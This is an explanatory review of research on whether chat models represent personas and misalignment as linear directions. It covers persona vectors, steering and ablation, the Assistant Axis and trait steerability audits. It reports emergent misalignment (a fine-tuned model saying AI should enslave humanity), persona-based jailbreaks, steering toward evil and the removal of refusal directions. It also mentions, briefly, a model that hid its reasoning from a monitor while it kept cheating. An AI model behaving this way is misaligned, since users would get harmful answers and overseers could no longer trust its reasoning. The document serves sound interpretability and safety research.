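# Are personas and misalignment represented as linear directions in chat models generally?

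## Background: what it means for a chat model to represent a trait as a direction

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude are mostly polite and helpful, and they refuse some requests. But a model may start to flatter a user, take on the voice of a fictional character or, after certain kinds of further training, give harmful advice on subjects that the training never covered. For a number of such traits, researchers have found a corresponding direction in the space of numbers that a model computes as it reads and writes. The further the model's internal state lies along that direction, the more strongly its answers tend to show the trait. Pushing the state one way or the other along the direction makes the trait stronger or weaker. Researchers disagree about how general this is, partly because they use terms loosely.

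*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) notes that the field has no precise definition of "persona" and uses the term interchangeably with trait, role and character. The paper treats a persona as a behavioural disposition, defined by a plain-language description and a rubric for scoring answers. In this literature, "evil" therefore means whatever a judge scores as evil under a particular rubric. "Misalignment" is about as loosely defined, and covers behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers and users want, especially harmful or deceptive behaviour.

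### Activations and the residual stream

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Nearly all current models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes a list of numbers called an activation. An activation usually holds several thousand numbers, so we can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

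Each transformer layer adds its output to the vector it received for each token and passes on the sum. This running total is called the residual stream, and most work on personas takes its measurements there. A direction is a vector in the same space, much as north-east is a direction on a map. The question is whether moving in that direction has a consistent meaning.

### From base model to chat model

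A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares a base model and a chat model on the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about Florida's governor, an executive order and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, the chat model, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

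Post-training turns a base model into a chat model, usually in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to predict the assistant's side of example conversations. Preference training then uses pairs of answers in which a person or another model has picked the better one. The classic approach trains a separate reward model on those choices, then trains the chat model to score highly on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chat model without a reward model, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Often there is a final stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts maths or coding problems and an automatic check determines the reward.

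*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process in terms of characters. A base model can play many characters because predicting text includes predicting what a given speaker would say next. Post-training teaches it to play one in particular, the helpful AI assistant. On this view, we can ask where the assistant sits among the other characters and whether the model ever shifts toward one of them.

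### The linear representation hypothesis

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of concepts as directions in a network back to the 1980s. The idea became famous in 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues examined word vectors, the lists of numbers that a small language model had learned for each word. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". The step from "man" to "woman" is therefore roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", and it looks like a gender direction. The pattern did not hold consistently across analogies. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, reached 75% on one set of analogies but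 less than 30% on a larger set.

In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues popularized the modern version of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong reading, on which all features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong reading (some models arrange the days of the week in a circle). The weak reading is almost impossible to refute because it allows exceptions. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of this kind is testable only once it names a model, a layer, a feature and a set of data. The same rule is useful for personas. For example, the claim that sycophancy is a direction can be tested only once someone specifies the model, the layer and the conversations.

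*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) is the best-known attempt to state the hypothesis mathematically. The paper distinguishes three ideas that share the name. The first is that the differences between matched pairs (king and queen, man and woman) all point the same way. The second is that a linear function of the model's internal state can measure the concept. The third is that adding a vector changes the concept without changing other concepts. The paper's theorems connect the three. A model's final step takes the dot product of the context's vector, λ, and each candidate word's vector, γ, and the probability of a word grows with exp(λ · γ). If the word-vector differences for a concept share a direction, then the log-odds between "king" and "queen", given that the next word is one of them, are a linear function of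 λ, with the same direction for every such pair. A companion theorem shows that adding the concept's vector in the context space raises the probability of "queen" relative to "king" without changing the odds between, say, English and French.

These results apply only to the last layer, as Lee and colleagues stress, and only to two-valued concepts that pairs of single-token words can express. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) aims to relax the second limit. Persona researchers mostly work in the middle layers, and no pair of words differs only in sycophancy, so the theorems give a reason to look for persona directions but prove nothing about them. They also don't explain why training should produce linear structure, though *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) offers a partial proof.

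Researchers usually compare two directions by cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Park and colleagues point out that stretching the space of word vectors, and shrinking the context space to compensate, can change these angles without changing any of the model's predictions. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but doubling the first coordinate gives (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6. Park and colleagues therefore define a different inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. Work on personas mostly uses the ordinary cosine. It is reasonable for comparing directions within one model and layer, but a cosine near 0 is weak evidence that two concepts are unrelated,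 because almost any two random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles.

### Extracting a direction

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the persona-vector method in 2025, and most later work on personas uses it or a close variant. A strong language model takes the name of a trait and a short description and writes pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions that a chat model receives before the user's first message. One prompt in each pair elicits the trait and the other suppresses it. *Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026) includes examples of the eliciting prompts. Under the one for "evil", the model is to give responses focused on "harming people and causing suffering". Under the one for "sycophantic", it is to agree with the user even at the expense of accuracy.

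According to *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026), the original pipeline used five pairs of prompts and forty questions per trait, with half of the questions for extraction and half for evaluation. The model under study answered every extraction question ten times under every prompt, giving 1,000 answers on each side of the contrast. Other studies have used far fewer. Moskvoretskii and colleagues generated 100 answers per persona, and *Neural Transparency* (2025) describes a set of 400 from a small Llama model.

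Next, a judge model scores the answers from 0 to 100. Wu and Henriksson kept only answers that scored at least 50 for both the intended trait and coherence. This filter removes answers that don't show the trait, since models do not always follow the instruction to express it. Kocielnik and colleagues did not use a filter when they built a direction for risk-seeking, and in some of the answers they averaged, the model began by saying that an AI has no free afternoons to spend. Their questions came from a set designed for the Big Five personality traits and included one about handling a looming deadline, so the risk-seeking answers were also spontaneous and unplanned. When the researchers steered with the resulting direction, the models rated themselves higher on every personality scale, including conscientiousness. A direction may therefore represent something broader than the trait the experimenter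 intended.

For each answer that survives, the researchers record the residual stream at a chosen layer, average it over the tokens of the answer, and so get one vector per answer. They then average these vectors over all answers that show the trait (m₊) and over all answers that show its opposite (m₋), and subtract:

v = m₊ − m₋

This is the difference in means. Subtracting cancels whatever the two sets of answers share, such as the topics of the questions, and leaves whatever differs on average, even if it is unrelated to the trait. Wu and Henriksson used a fixed layer near the middle of each model, while the original method, as Lambert describes it, uses whichever layer works best for steering. Lu and colleagues applied much the same method to 275 roles, from "engineer" to "ghost", and then subtracted the average of the role vectors from the activation of the model answering as itself.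 They named that difference the Assistant Axis.

Researchers can also find directions with linear probes and sparse autoencoders. A linear probe is a classifier that learns, from labelled activations, which weighted sum of their values best predicts the label. Lampinen and colleagues gave a model yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, recorded activations for both the right and the wrong answer, and fitted a logistic regression to tell them apart. A probe can use anything that improves its predictions, so it can pick up correlated concepts. If French text in the data were mostly about men, a probe for French could partly detect whether text is about men. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to break activations into many rarely active features. Each feature has its own direction and often a recognisable meaning, such as the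 Golden Gate Bridge.

### Reading, steering and ablating

Once researchers have a direction they can do three things with it. Write û for v scaled to length one, and h for an activation. The projection of h on the direction is a single number:

p = h · û

Additive steering moves the activation along the direction by an amount α:

h′ = h + αû

Directional ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction and keeps the rest:

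h″ = h − (h · û)û

A two-dimensional example shows how these work. Suppose the average activation with the trait is (4, 1) and the average for its opposite is (1, −3). The difference in means is v = (3, 4), which has length 5, so û = (0.6, 0.8). Take a new activation, h = (2, 1). Its projection is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. The trait average projects to 3.2 and the opposite average to −1.8, so h is closer to the trait along this direction. Steering h by 2 units along the direction gives (3.2, 2.6), with a projection of 4.0. Ablation instead gives (0.8, −0.6), whose projection is 0. Ablation gives every activation this same projection, so later layers can no longer use the direction to distinguish activations, but it does not turn the trait into its opposite.

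Projection is useful for monitoring because, as Lambert explains, the projection at the last token of the prompt predicts how strongly the answer will show a trait before the model starts writing it. Steering is applied again at every token the model writes. For "evil", Lambert describes slightly less ethical advice at a coefficient of 0.5, suggestions of manipulation and deception at 1.5, and extreme content at 2.5. These coefficients can't be compared directly across papers because papers scale them differently. Wu and Henriksson add multiples of v at its original length, so a coefficient of 2 in the toy example would add (6, 8), five times as much as 2 units of û. Moskvoretskii and colleagues express the steering strength as a fraction of the typical length of the model's activations, and Kocielnik and colleagues as a multiple of how much activations normally vary along the direction.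 Ablation experiments also differ in whether they edit one layer or every layer. To remove several directions at once, researchers first make them perpendicular to one another and then subtract the projection on each.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that they also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a press summary in Japanese, the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. In some answers, the model said that AI should enslave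 humanity. In *Emergent Misalignment*, the paper that first described the effect, Betley's group found that adding a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a class on computer security, prevented the misalignment, so the code alone does not account for the change.

Follow-up studies often fine-tune with low-rank adapters, which keep a model's original weights fixed and add small matrices that restrict the change in weights to a few dimensions. Researchers compute a misalignment direction by subtracting the average activation over aligned answers from the average over misaligned ones. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) does this with 50 pairs of answers and cautions that the direction may also encode differences in content or style.

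### Readable, controllable, unique

The statement that a model represents a trait as a direction can mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that the trait is readable, meaning that the projection on the direction predicts whether, or how strongly, the trait is present. To support this claim, the direction has to work on examples that were not used to find it, preferably with different wording and topics. The result can depend on how the trait is defined. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Neel Nanda and colleagues of a small model that had learned the board game Othello. Linear probes for black versus white pieces were only 62–75% accurate, but probes for "my piece" versus "your piece" reached 99%. A failed probe may therefore mean that the experimenter's definition of the concept differs from the model's representation of it. A successful probe shows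 that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it.

Controllability requires that moving activations along the direction changes behaviour in the expected way, on new prompts, and by more than an equally large push in a random direction. The comparison with a random direction is necessary because any large enough push changes behaviour. In Wu and Henriksson's experiments on short school answers, steering the model Qwen3-4B toward the opposite of a trait lowered the quality of its answers for every opposite they tried, including "factual" and "serious". The choice of measure also matters, because questionnaires alone can make a trait look more controllable than it is. Kocielnik and colleagues took directions from descriptions of risk-taking people and from broad personality profiles, and compared their effects with those of random directions. On questionnaires about the model's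 own attitude to risk, the directions beat the random ones in 31 of 40 tests. In card and balloon games where the model actually had to take risks, they did so in none of 40.

The strongest claim is that only one direction represents the trait. Neither successful steering nor successful ablation can establish this. If a behaviour depends on two components at once, removing either will stop it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Anna Soligo and colleagues removed a single misalignment direction at every layer of a fine-tuned model and cut its rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. They noted that this does not rule out a more complex representation with several dimensions.

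To test whether a direction is unique, researchers look for other directions that affect the same behaviour. One method is to remove everything a candidate shares with the directions already found and check whether it still works. Kocielnik and colleagues did this with two families of directions that changed behaviour in the risk games, one built from task instructions and the other from the model's own choices. The families kept 92% of their effect after their overlap was removed, so at least two separate directions could change the same behaviour. These directions do not necessarily represent the same concept, because most of the instruction-based family's effect disappeared once the researchers removed surface cues, mainly cues about choosing larger quantities. Another method is to estimate the steering dimensionality, the smallest number of directions that together reliably induce and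 suppress a behaviour. An estimate of one is weak evidence of uniqueness if the search for other directions was not thorough.

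## Four positions on how general these directions are

Most researchers in this area accept that some traits can be read and controlled through linear directions in some chat models. They disagree about where the directions come from, how many a behaviour needs and how widely each one applies. The inheritance view is that a model learns the directions in pretraining and keeps them. The post-training view is that chat training determines which traits a model shows, hides or resists, so its directions mainly reflect that training. The multidimensional view is that a behaviour needs more than one direction. The local view is that a direction applies only to the data and context it came from.

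### General and inherited

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the fullest case for inheritance in *The Persona Selection Model*. They start from what a model must do to predict the next token. In one of their examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A model can't continue that story well without keeping track of what each of them wants and knows. Pretraining thus supplies the many characters from which post-training selects and refines the Assistant.

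Stated formally, the persona selection model treats post-training as updating on evidence. A base model has a probability distribution over personas, including many possible versions of the Assistant. Each training example, an answer y to an input x, makes the personas that would have given that answer more probable and the others less probable. In the notation of Bayes' rule:

P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, persona) × P(persona)

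Some made-up numbers show how this could produce emergent misalignment. Suppose the Assistant starts with a 90% chance of being honest and a 10% chance of being malicious, and that an honest character leaves a security hole in code 1% of the time and a malicious one 50%. After one insecure answer, the probability of malice rises from 10% to about 85% (0.05 divided by 0.059). A malicious character would also give bad medical advice, so the change affects answers well beyond code. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would have supplied it, and the probabilities would hardly change. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why a harmless reason for the code prevents the misalignment, though they think it is somewhat too strong to treat fine-tuning as only an update of this kind.

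The theory is about characters and does not by itself imply that models store traits as directions. The further argument for directions is that traits in human writing come in clusters, so knowing one thing about a character helps to predict many others. If a hundred traits vary mostly along three scales, a model can place a character roughly on all hundred with three numbers. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper on which parts of a language model could count as a mind, similarly describes persona directions as organising whole profiles of dispositions, which makes it easy for the model to select a persona that suits the context.

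People write the training text, so the scales should also resemble the ones people use to judge each other. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) report this resemblance for 385 traits, with social warmth and intellectual competence as two dominant axes. If the resemblance comes from human text, models from different companies should learn similar axes. But Geng and colleagues studied only one chat model, so their result cannot show which stage of training produced the resemblance.

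Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect these representations to survive post-training. One is that post-training may teach little that is fundamentally new. For example, a base model can already write good code, but it often writes bad code because bad code is common in its training text. The other is that reusing an existing ability to simulate people is easier than building a new kind of agent. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for many purposes. Both reasons could weaken as developers do more post-training. Marks and colleagues had not noticed the theory becoming a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they describe this as an intuitive impression.

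If the inheritance view is right, a direction taken from a base model should steer the chat model built on it, and prompts and fine-tuning should shift a trait along the same direction. A probe should also transfer better to new data if its only input is a model's position among personas, because it is then less able to fit the quirks of one dataset. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, found better transfer for most pairs of datasets in two small Llama models.

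Marks and colleagues point out a bias in the evidence for their own theory. Representations inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those a model learns later. If so, researchers will mostly find inherited ones, even if many others exist.

### Organised by post-training

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, start from the finished chat model and argue that post-training largely fixes what it does by default, what it suppresses and what it refuses to do. They consider it misleading to treat a persona vector as a slider for a trait, because steering barely changes some traits and researchers cannot extract a vector for others. They use the vectors to map what training did to a particular model.

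Their map sorts traits into three classes. A judge scores each trait from 0 to 100, first without steering and then at the strongest steering setting. A trait is "natural" if it scores at least 70 without steering and steering adds no more than 10 points. It is "steerable" if it starts below 70 and gains at least 10. It is "intractable" if it starts below 70 and its score hardly changes, or if the model will not produce the examples needed to compute a vector.

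The argument for this view is that the classes should depend on the norms a developer trained for. A model trained to complete tasks will already be resourceful and goal-oriented, so steering toward those traits adds little. Steering should have the most effect on traits that training discouraged or left alone, such as exaggeration and sycophancy. The same list of traits should therefore divide into classes differently in two models with different post-training.

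Part of this pattern could come from the scoring. A trait that starts at 92 can gain at most 8 points, so the strongest defaults cannot count as steerable. Steering away from each trait would be a better test, but Zeng and colleagues did not do this systematically. They also compared only two models, which differ in family and size as well as in post-training, and they treat the differences as exploratory findings.

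Some "intractable" cases may still have a direction for the trait. Researchers usually find the direction by averaging examples, and a model that refuses to play an evil character gives them none. Post-training had blocked this method in one model, but Zeng and colleagues still steered it with a vector for "evil" taken from a less restricted version of the model.

### More than one dimension

The multidimensional view combines two easily confused claims, that a single behaviour can have several directions and that a model needs many directions to represent all of its possible personas. If each of a thousand traits had exactly one direction, only the second claim would be true.

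Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, make the first claim about refusal. They require two things of a refusal direction. Adding more of it must make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it must make the model answer harmful requests while leaving its behaviour on harmless ones alone. They then look for a whole region of directions that meet both conditions, which they call a concept cone. Take N vectors of length one, b₁ to b_N, all at right angles to each other. The cone contains every combination

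r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0 and at least one above 0

If b₁ is (1, 0) and b₂ is (0, 1), the cone is a quarter of the plane, which contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (−0.6, 0.8). The coefficients cannot be negative because moving backwards along b₁ might weaken refusal instead of strengthening it.

On this account, a difference in means finds one of infinitely many usable directions. Steering successfully with several directions does not prove that there is a cone, because even if refusal depended on one direction, adding any vector that points partly the same way would increase refusal. The removal condition is harder to meet by accident, since removing a vector that only partly overlaps with the true direction will often leave much of the signal in place. The account predicts that a thorough search will find directions that work independently, and that removing several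 will do more than removing one.

The second claim is about how many dimensions persona space has. Lu and colleagues needed four to seven dimensions to account for 70% of the variation among traits in three models. That is a small number, but the other 30% could include rare behaviour that matters a great deal for safety.

Some alignment researchers expect a much larger space, of roughly a thousand dimensions. They reason that many kinds of behaviour occur together in pretraining text, because one fact about a writer and a situation predicts many others. The space should therefore be much richer than a single scale from good to evil, yet far simpler than a large model's trillions of parameters. The figure of a thousand is a guess that guides their research. If it is about right, developers could describe the character they want with a manageable set of numbers.

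The same researchers worry that if developers train bad behaviour out of the thousand dimensions they can see, it may move to another thousand that nobody is watching. In a similar case, a model trained against a monitor that read its written reasoning learned to hide its reasoning and kept cheating. The researchers therefore want to avoid training against the measurements that people rely on. They also doubt that structure learned from human behaviour would stay the same in a system far more capable than people.

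Marks and colleagues suggest that a model trained to keep users engaged might learn a simple mechanism that switches to whichever persona holds the user's attention, even if no single persona has the goal of keeping users engaged. Monitoring each persona's traits could miss this mechanism.

### Local to the data and context

Lampinen and colleagues argue that a direction that tracks a concept in a set of examples does not necessarily represent that concept. A probe that separates true from false answers in ordinary conversations may have found a direction for truth, or one for the answer that the situation calls for. Post-training rewards true answers, so the two usually coincide. They differ if the user announces that today is opposite day, or draws the model into playing a character with odd beliefs. The direction may then score false answers as true, and steering along it may have the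 opposite of its usual effect.

This matters for monitoring because a reassuring score late in a conversation may not mean what it meant at the start. The paper's evidence comes from a small set of conversations and mostly concerns factuality, with some on ethics. It doesn't settle whether directions for traits such as sycophancy reverse in the same way.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, make the local case for misalignment. They reject both a general misalignment direction and the idea that fine-tuning gives a model an evil persona. In their view, harmful behaviour spreads from its training data much as any other learned behaviour does, mostly to prompts that the model already represented as similar. They measure similarity in the original model, before the harmful fine-tuning. If h is the activation for a new prompt and μ is the average activation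 over the fine-tuning prompts, the distance is

d = 1 − cos(h, μ)

If Li and colleagues are right, harmful answers should become rarer as d, the distance from the training data, grows. A model that had simply become evil should be about as harmful far from the training data as near it. They found the predicted decline after fine-tuning, but no consistent decline when they used a prompt to make a model act evil. They also expect different training data to produce different misalignment directions, so removing one model's direction may not help another.

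They reject a single direction that works regardless of the training data, but their position is still compatible with linear structure. When they reworded prompts or added random tokens to them, their best predictor of the change in harmfulness was a direction fitted separately for each fine-tuned model.

### Where the positions conflict

These positions are largely compatible. A model could learn several directions for a trait in pretraining and keep them all, while post-training sets how strongly the trait shows by default. Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe something close to this: "Pretraining sets the persona; post-training only tunes its volume". Zeng and colleagues' three classes mostly concern how strongly traits show, so they conflict with inheritance from pretraining only if post-training also creates directions or substantially changes them. Marks and colleagues accept that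 some representations in chat models are new.

The inheritance and local views both allow a model's behaviour to change during a conversation. Anthropic's summary of the Assistant Axis research describes the models studied as "only loosely tethered" to the Assistant. On the inheritance view, the model's position changes along fixed directions, while on the local view the directions themselves can change, so that the same score means something different. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that the reversals they found happen because the model is playing a role, which fits the persona selection model well. But that theory can be right about roles even if a fixed direction is a poor way to monitor them.

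Li and colleagues' findings are harder to explain under the inheritance view. Its defenders can reply that the persona selection model doesn't predict one consistent character, since the context also affects which persona appears. A model might have learned that the Assistant is malicious mainly when giving advice. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test unless its defenders say in advance which contexts should bring out the malicious persona.

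A cone could reconcile some of the local results with shared structure, because training on different data might produce different directions within it. However, two directions in a cone of the kind Wollschläger and colleagues define are at most 90 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity cannot be negative. Clearly negative similarities between misalignment directions would therefore count against a shared cone, unless the directions also contain unrelated differences in style or format.

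| Observation | One prediction | Rival prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a chat model with a direction from its base model | Inheritance: the direction still controls the trait | Strong post-training view: it fails for traits that chat training created or rebuilt |
| Searching for more directions after finding one that works | One direction per behaviour: the search finds only near-copies | Multidimensional: it finds directions that work independently |
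| Comparing misalignment directions from different harmful datasets | Inheritance: they are similar, and removing one helps both models | Local: they differ, and removing one may not help the other model |
| Testing a misaligned model far from its fine-tuning data | Inheritance: harm continues wherever the same character would cause it | Local: harm declines with distance |
| Steering late in a long role-play | Inheritance: the direction has its usual effect | Local: the effect can weaken or reverse |
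| Training a behaviour out along one direction | One direction per behaviour: the behaviour stops | Multidimensional: it can return along another direction |

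## How widely persona directions are found across traits and models

The original persona-vector work covered a handful of traits, such as "evil", sycophancy and hallucination. In 2026 researchers applied the method to hundreds of roles and dozens of traits in several families of chat model. They could compute a direction for nearly everything they tried. Steering along those directions worked much less consistently, though some of the failures provide little evidence about whether the trait is linear.

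### A map of 275 roles

The largest of these studies is by Lu and colleagues, who found the Assistant Axis. They used three chat models whose weights anyone can download: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. (27B means 27 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.) For each of 275 roles, a model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, which gave 1,200 answers. The questions are meant to bring out differences between characters. One is about people who take credit for others' work, which an acerbic character and a diplomatic one should answer differently.

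A judge model sorted the answers into full role-play, partial role-play (where the model still calls itself an AI) and no role-play. Lu and colleagues averaged the full and partial answers separately and kept any group with at least ten answers, so one role could produce two vectors. This produced 377 to 463 vectors per model.

They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. If a few of these components account for most of the variation, a few numbers are enough to describe each role fairly well. Depending on the model, between 4 and 19 components accounted for 70% of the variance among roles, which is a small number given that activations have thousands of dimensions. (The range of four to seven given earlier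 was for traits, which Lu and colleagues analysed separately.)

Two models' activation spaces have different coordinates, so we can't compare their components directly. Lu and colleagues instead measured how closely each role lined up with a component in each model, then correlated those measurements between models. For the first component, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants are at one end of this component, and bards, ghosts and leviathans are at the other.

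The other components are less similar across models. In Qwen and Llama, the second component runs from collective roles (swarm, hive) to individual ones (teenager, procrastinator), and the two models' versions correlate at 0.89. Gemma's second component seems to separate informal roles from systematic ones, and correlates with the other two models' at below 0.61. The third components of Qwen and Llama correlate at 0.56, and Gemma's is nearly unrelated to either.

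The first component may be similar across the three models partly because they all played the same roles under the same prompts. The list of roles mixes office jobs with mythical creatures, and a list of professions alone might have produced a different first component. Principal component analysis finds components in any set of points, including points on a curve, so a small number of components does not show that moving along one has a consistent effect.

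Averaging over hundreds of answers also removes most of the variation that comes from topic and wording. On 18,777 ordinary assistant answers, the persona components accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations, which is a large share for something as general as persona. Lu and colleagues think the rest mostly reflects the content and syntax of the answers, but it could also include some aspects of character that this analysis would miss.

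### Steering along the Assistant Axis

When a model answers as itself, its average activation lies almost at one end of the first component. On a scale where 0 and 1 mark the two most extreme roles, it was within 0.03 of one end, compared with at least 0.27 from either end on each of the next nine components. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the direction from the average role activation, counting only full role-play, to the model's default activation. In the middle layer of all three models, the axis has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component. They recommend using the axis instead of the first component because that component might represent something else in another model.

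The test of whether the axis controls behaviour used 50 roles close to the assistant end, such as lawyer and debugger. Models usually play these roles while still calling themselves an AI. Steering away from the assistant end made all three models more likely to stop calling themselves an AI. Qwen tended to invent a human life for itself, Gemma tended to take on nonhuman characters, and Llama did each equally often.

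The kind of effect also changed as steering grew stronger. When Qwen was asked for its name while playing a debugger, it at first gave its real name and developer. With moderate steering, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, it said it was C-17, a coder who prays to the god of the code. Under the most extreme steering, Llama and Gemma both wrote mystical, poetic prose. The axis controls how far a model moves from its default character, but does not by itself determine which character replaces it.

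Lu and colleagues had Qwen play a role for one turn, then asked it a harmful question. The further its first answer lay from the assistant end of the axis, the more often its second answer was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. However, this distance doesn't measure how harmful a role is, because "demon" led to more harmful answers than "angel" even though the two are about equally far from the assistant.

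Steering toward the assistant helped against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The team tested 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a prompt that assigns a persona likely to answer it. Without steering, these produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Steering substantially reduced the rate. The model often still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. For example, Llama, in the role of an eco-extremist, suggested boycotts instead of vandalism.

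Constant steering changes every answer, including those that were already fine. Lu and colleagues therefore also tried activation capping, which acts only when the projection p falls below a threshold τ:

h′ = h + max(τ − p, 0) û

In the two-dimensional example used earlier, û was (0.6, 0.8) and the activation (2, 1) had a projection of 2. With a threshold of 3, capping moves the activation to (2.6, 1.8), whose projection is 3. Capping doesn't change activations whose projection is already 3 or more. Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers, or 16 of Llama's 80, cut harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no overall loss on tests of maths, knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and threshold by trying many settings on the same kinds of test, so performance on new tasks could be worse. They also doubt that a single linear direction captures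 everything about the Assistant.

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) used role vectors, each pointing from the default assistant to one role, to make Gemma and Qwen less sycophantic. These vectors rivalled one built specifically for sycophancy from labelled answers. A direction can therefore control sycophancy without having been extracted for that purpose, which is a reason for caution about calling any single vector "the" sycophancy direction.

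### An audit of 53 traits

Lu and colleagues mostly studied one axis in depth, while Zeng and colleagues examined how many separate traits respond to steering. They compiled 53 traits in four domains and tested them in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. They sorted the traits into the three classes described earlier: natural (already scoring at least 70 out of 100), steerable (scoring lower, but raised by at least 10 points) and intractable.

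| Domain | Examples | Number of traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | empathy, premature reassurance | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| Generic | sycophantic, sarcastic, extraverted | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Elementary teaching | patient, playful | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agentic | resourceful, goal-oriented | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

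(The generic count for gpt-oss-20b leaves out "evil", for which the model produced no usable examples.)

28 of 53 traits were steerable in Qwen3-8B and 18 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. The most steerable traits were exaggerated or undesirable styles, with "hyperbolic" first in both models. The models' default traits look much like what a developer would want. Six clinician traits appeared by default in both models, and all six were among the seven that a psychologist who had not seen the results marked as desirable.

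Persona directions may work for more than the third to a half of traits where the study found that they do. Most of the remaining traits are natural ones, and because of the ceiling on their scores, the study gives little evidence about whether they are linear. The labels mostly reflect what the models do by default. Zeng and colleagues guessed each label without steering, mainly from whether the baseline score reached 70, and were right for 92.5% of traits in Qwen3-8B and 88.5% in gpt-oss-20b.

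Being the assistant is a natural trait for chat models, and their default activation already lies at the assistant end of the Assistant Axis. Steering away from that end still changed the models' behaviour a great deal, and steering toward it helped after a jailbreak had pushed them away. Other natural traits, such as patience, might respond in the same way to negative steering, or to positive steering after a prompt has made the model impatient. Until someone runs those tests, natural traits provide no evidence for or against linearity.

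A ceiling effect is a weaker explanation for traits that start close to the cut-off of 70, since their scores can still rise by about 30 points. Only five traits in Qwen3-8B and one in gpt-oss-20b started within 5 points of the cut-off.

The four intractable generic traits in gpt-oss-20b are better evidence against a general rule, because their scores had room to rise and barely did. Zeng and colleagues report that personality directions that worked easily in Qwen3-8B had much less effect in gpt-oss-20b. But they average the gain over all the layers they tried, usually five, which could hide some successes. A trait that gained 40 points at one layer and nothing at the other four would average 8 and count as a failure. Changing the required gain to 5 or 15 points relabels up to ten traits in a model. The broad differences between domains remain, but the label for any one trait can depend on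 the threshold.

### Combining traits

Steering Qwen3-8B toward two traits at once often failed to produce both, which suggests that the traits are not independent directions with effects that simply add up. Zeng and colleagues tried all 171 pairs of generic traits, adding both vectors at full strength at layer 20. In 64 pairs, both traits stayed strong. In 67, one trait dominated, and in 40, both fell more than 20 points below the level each had reached alone. All 40 of those pairs combined two steerable traits, and none included a natural trait.

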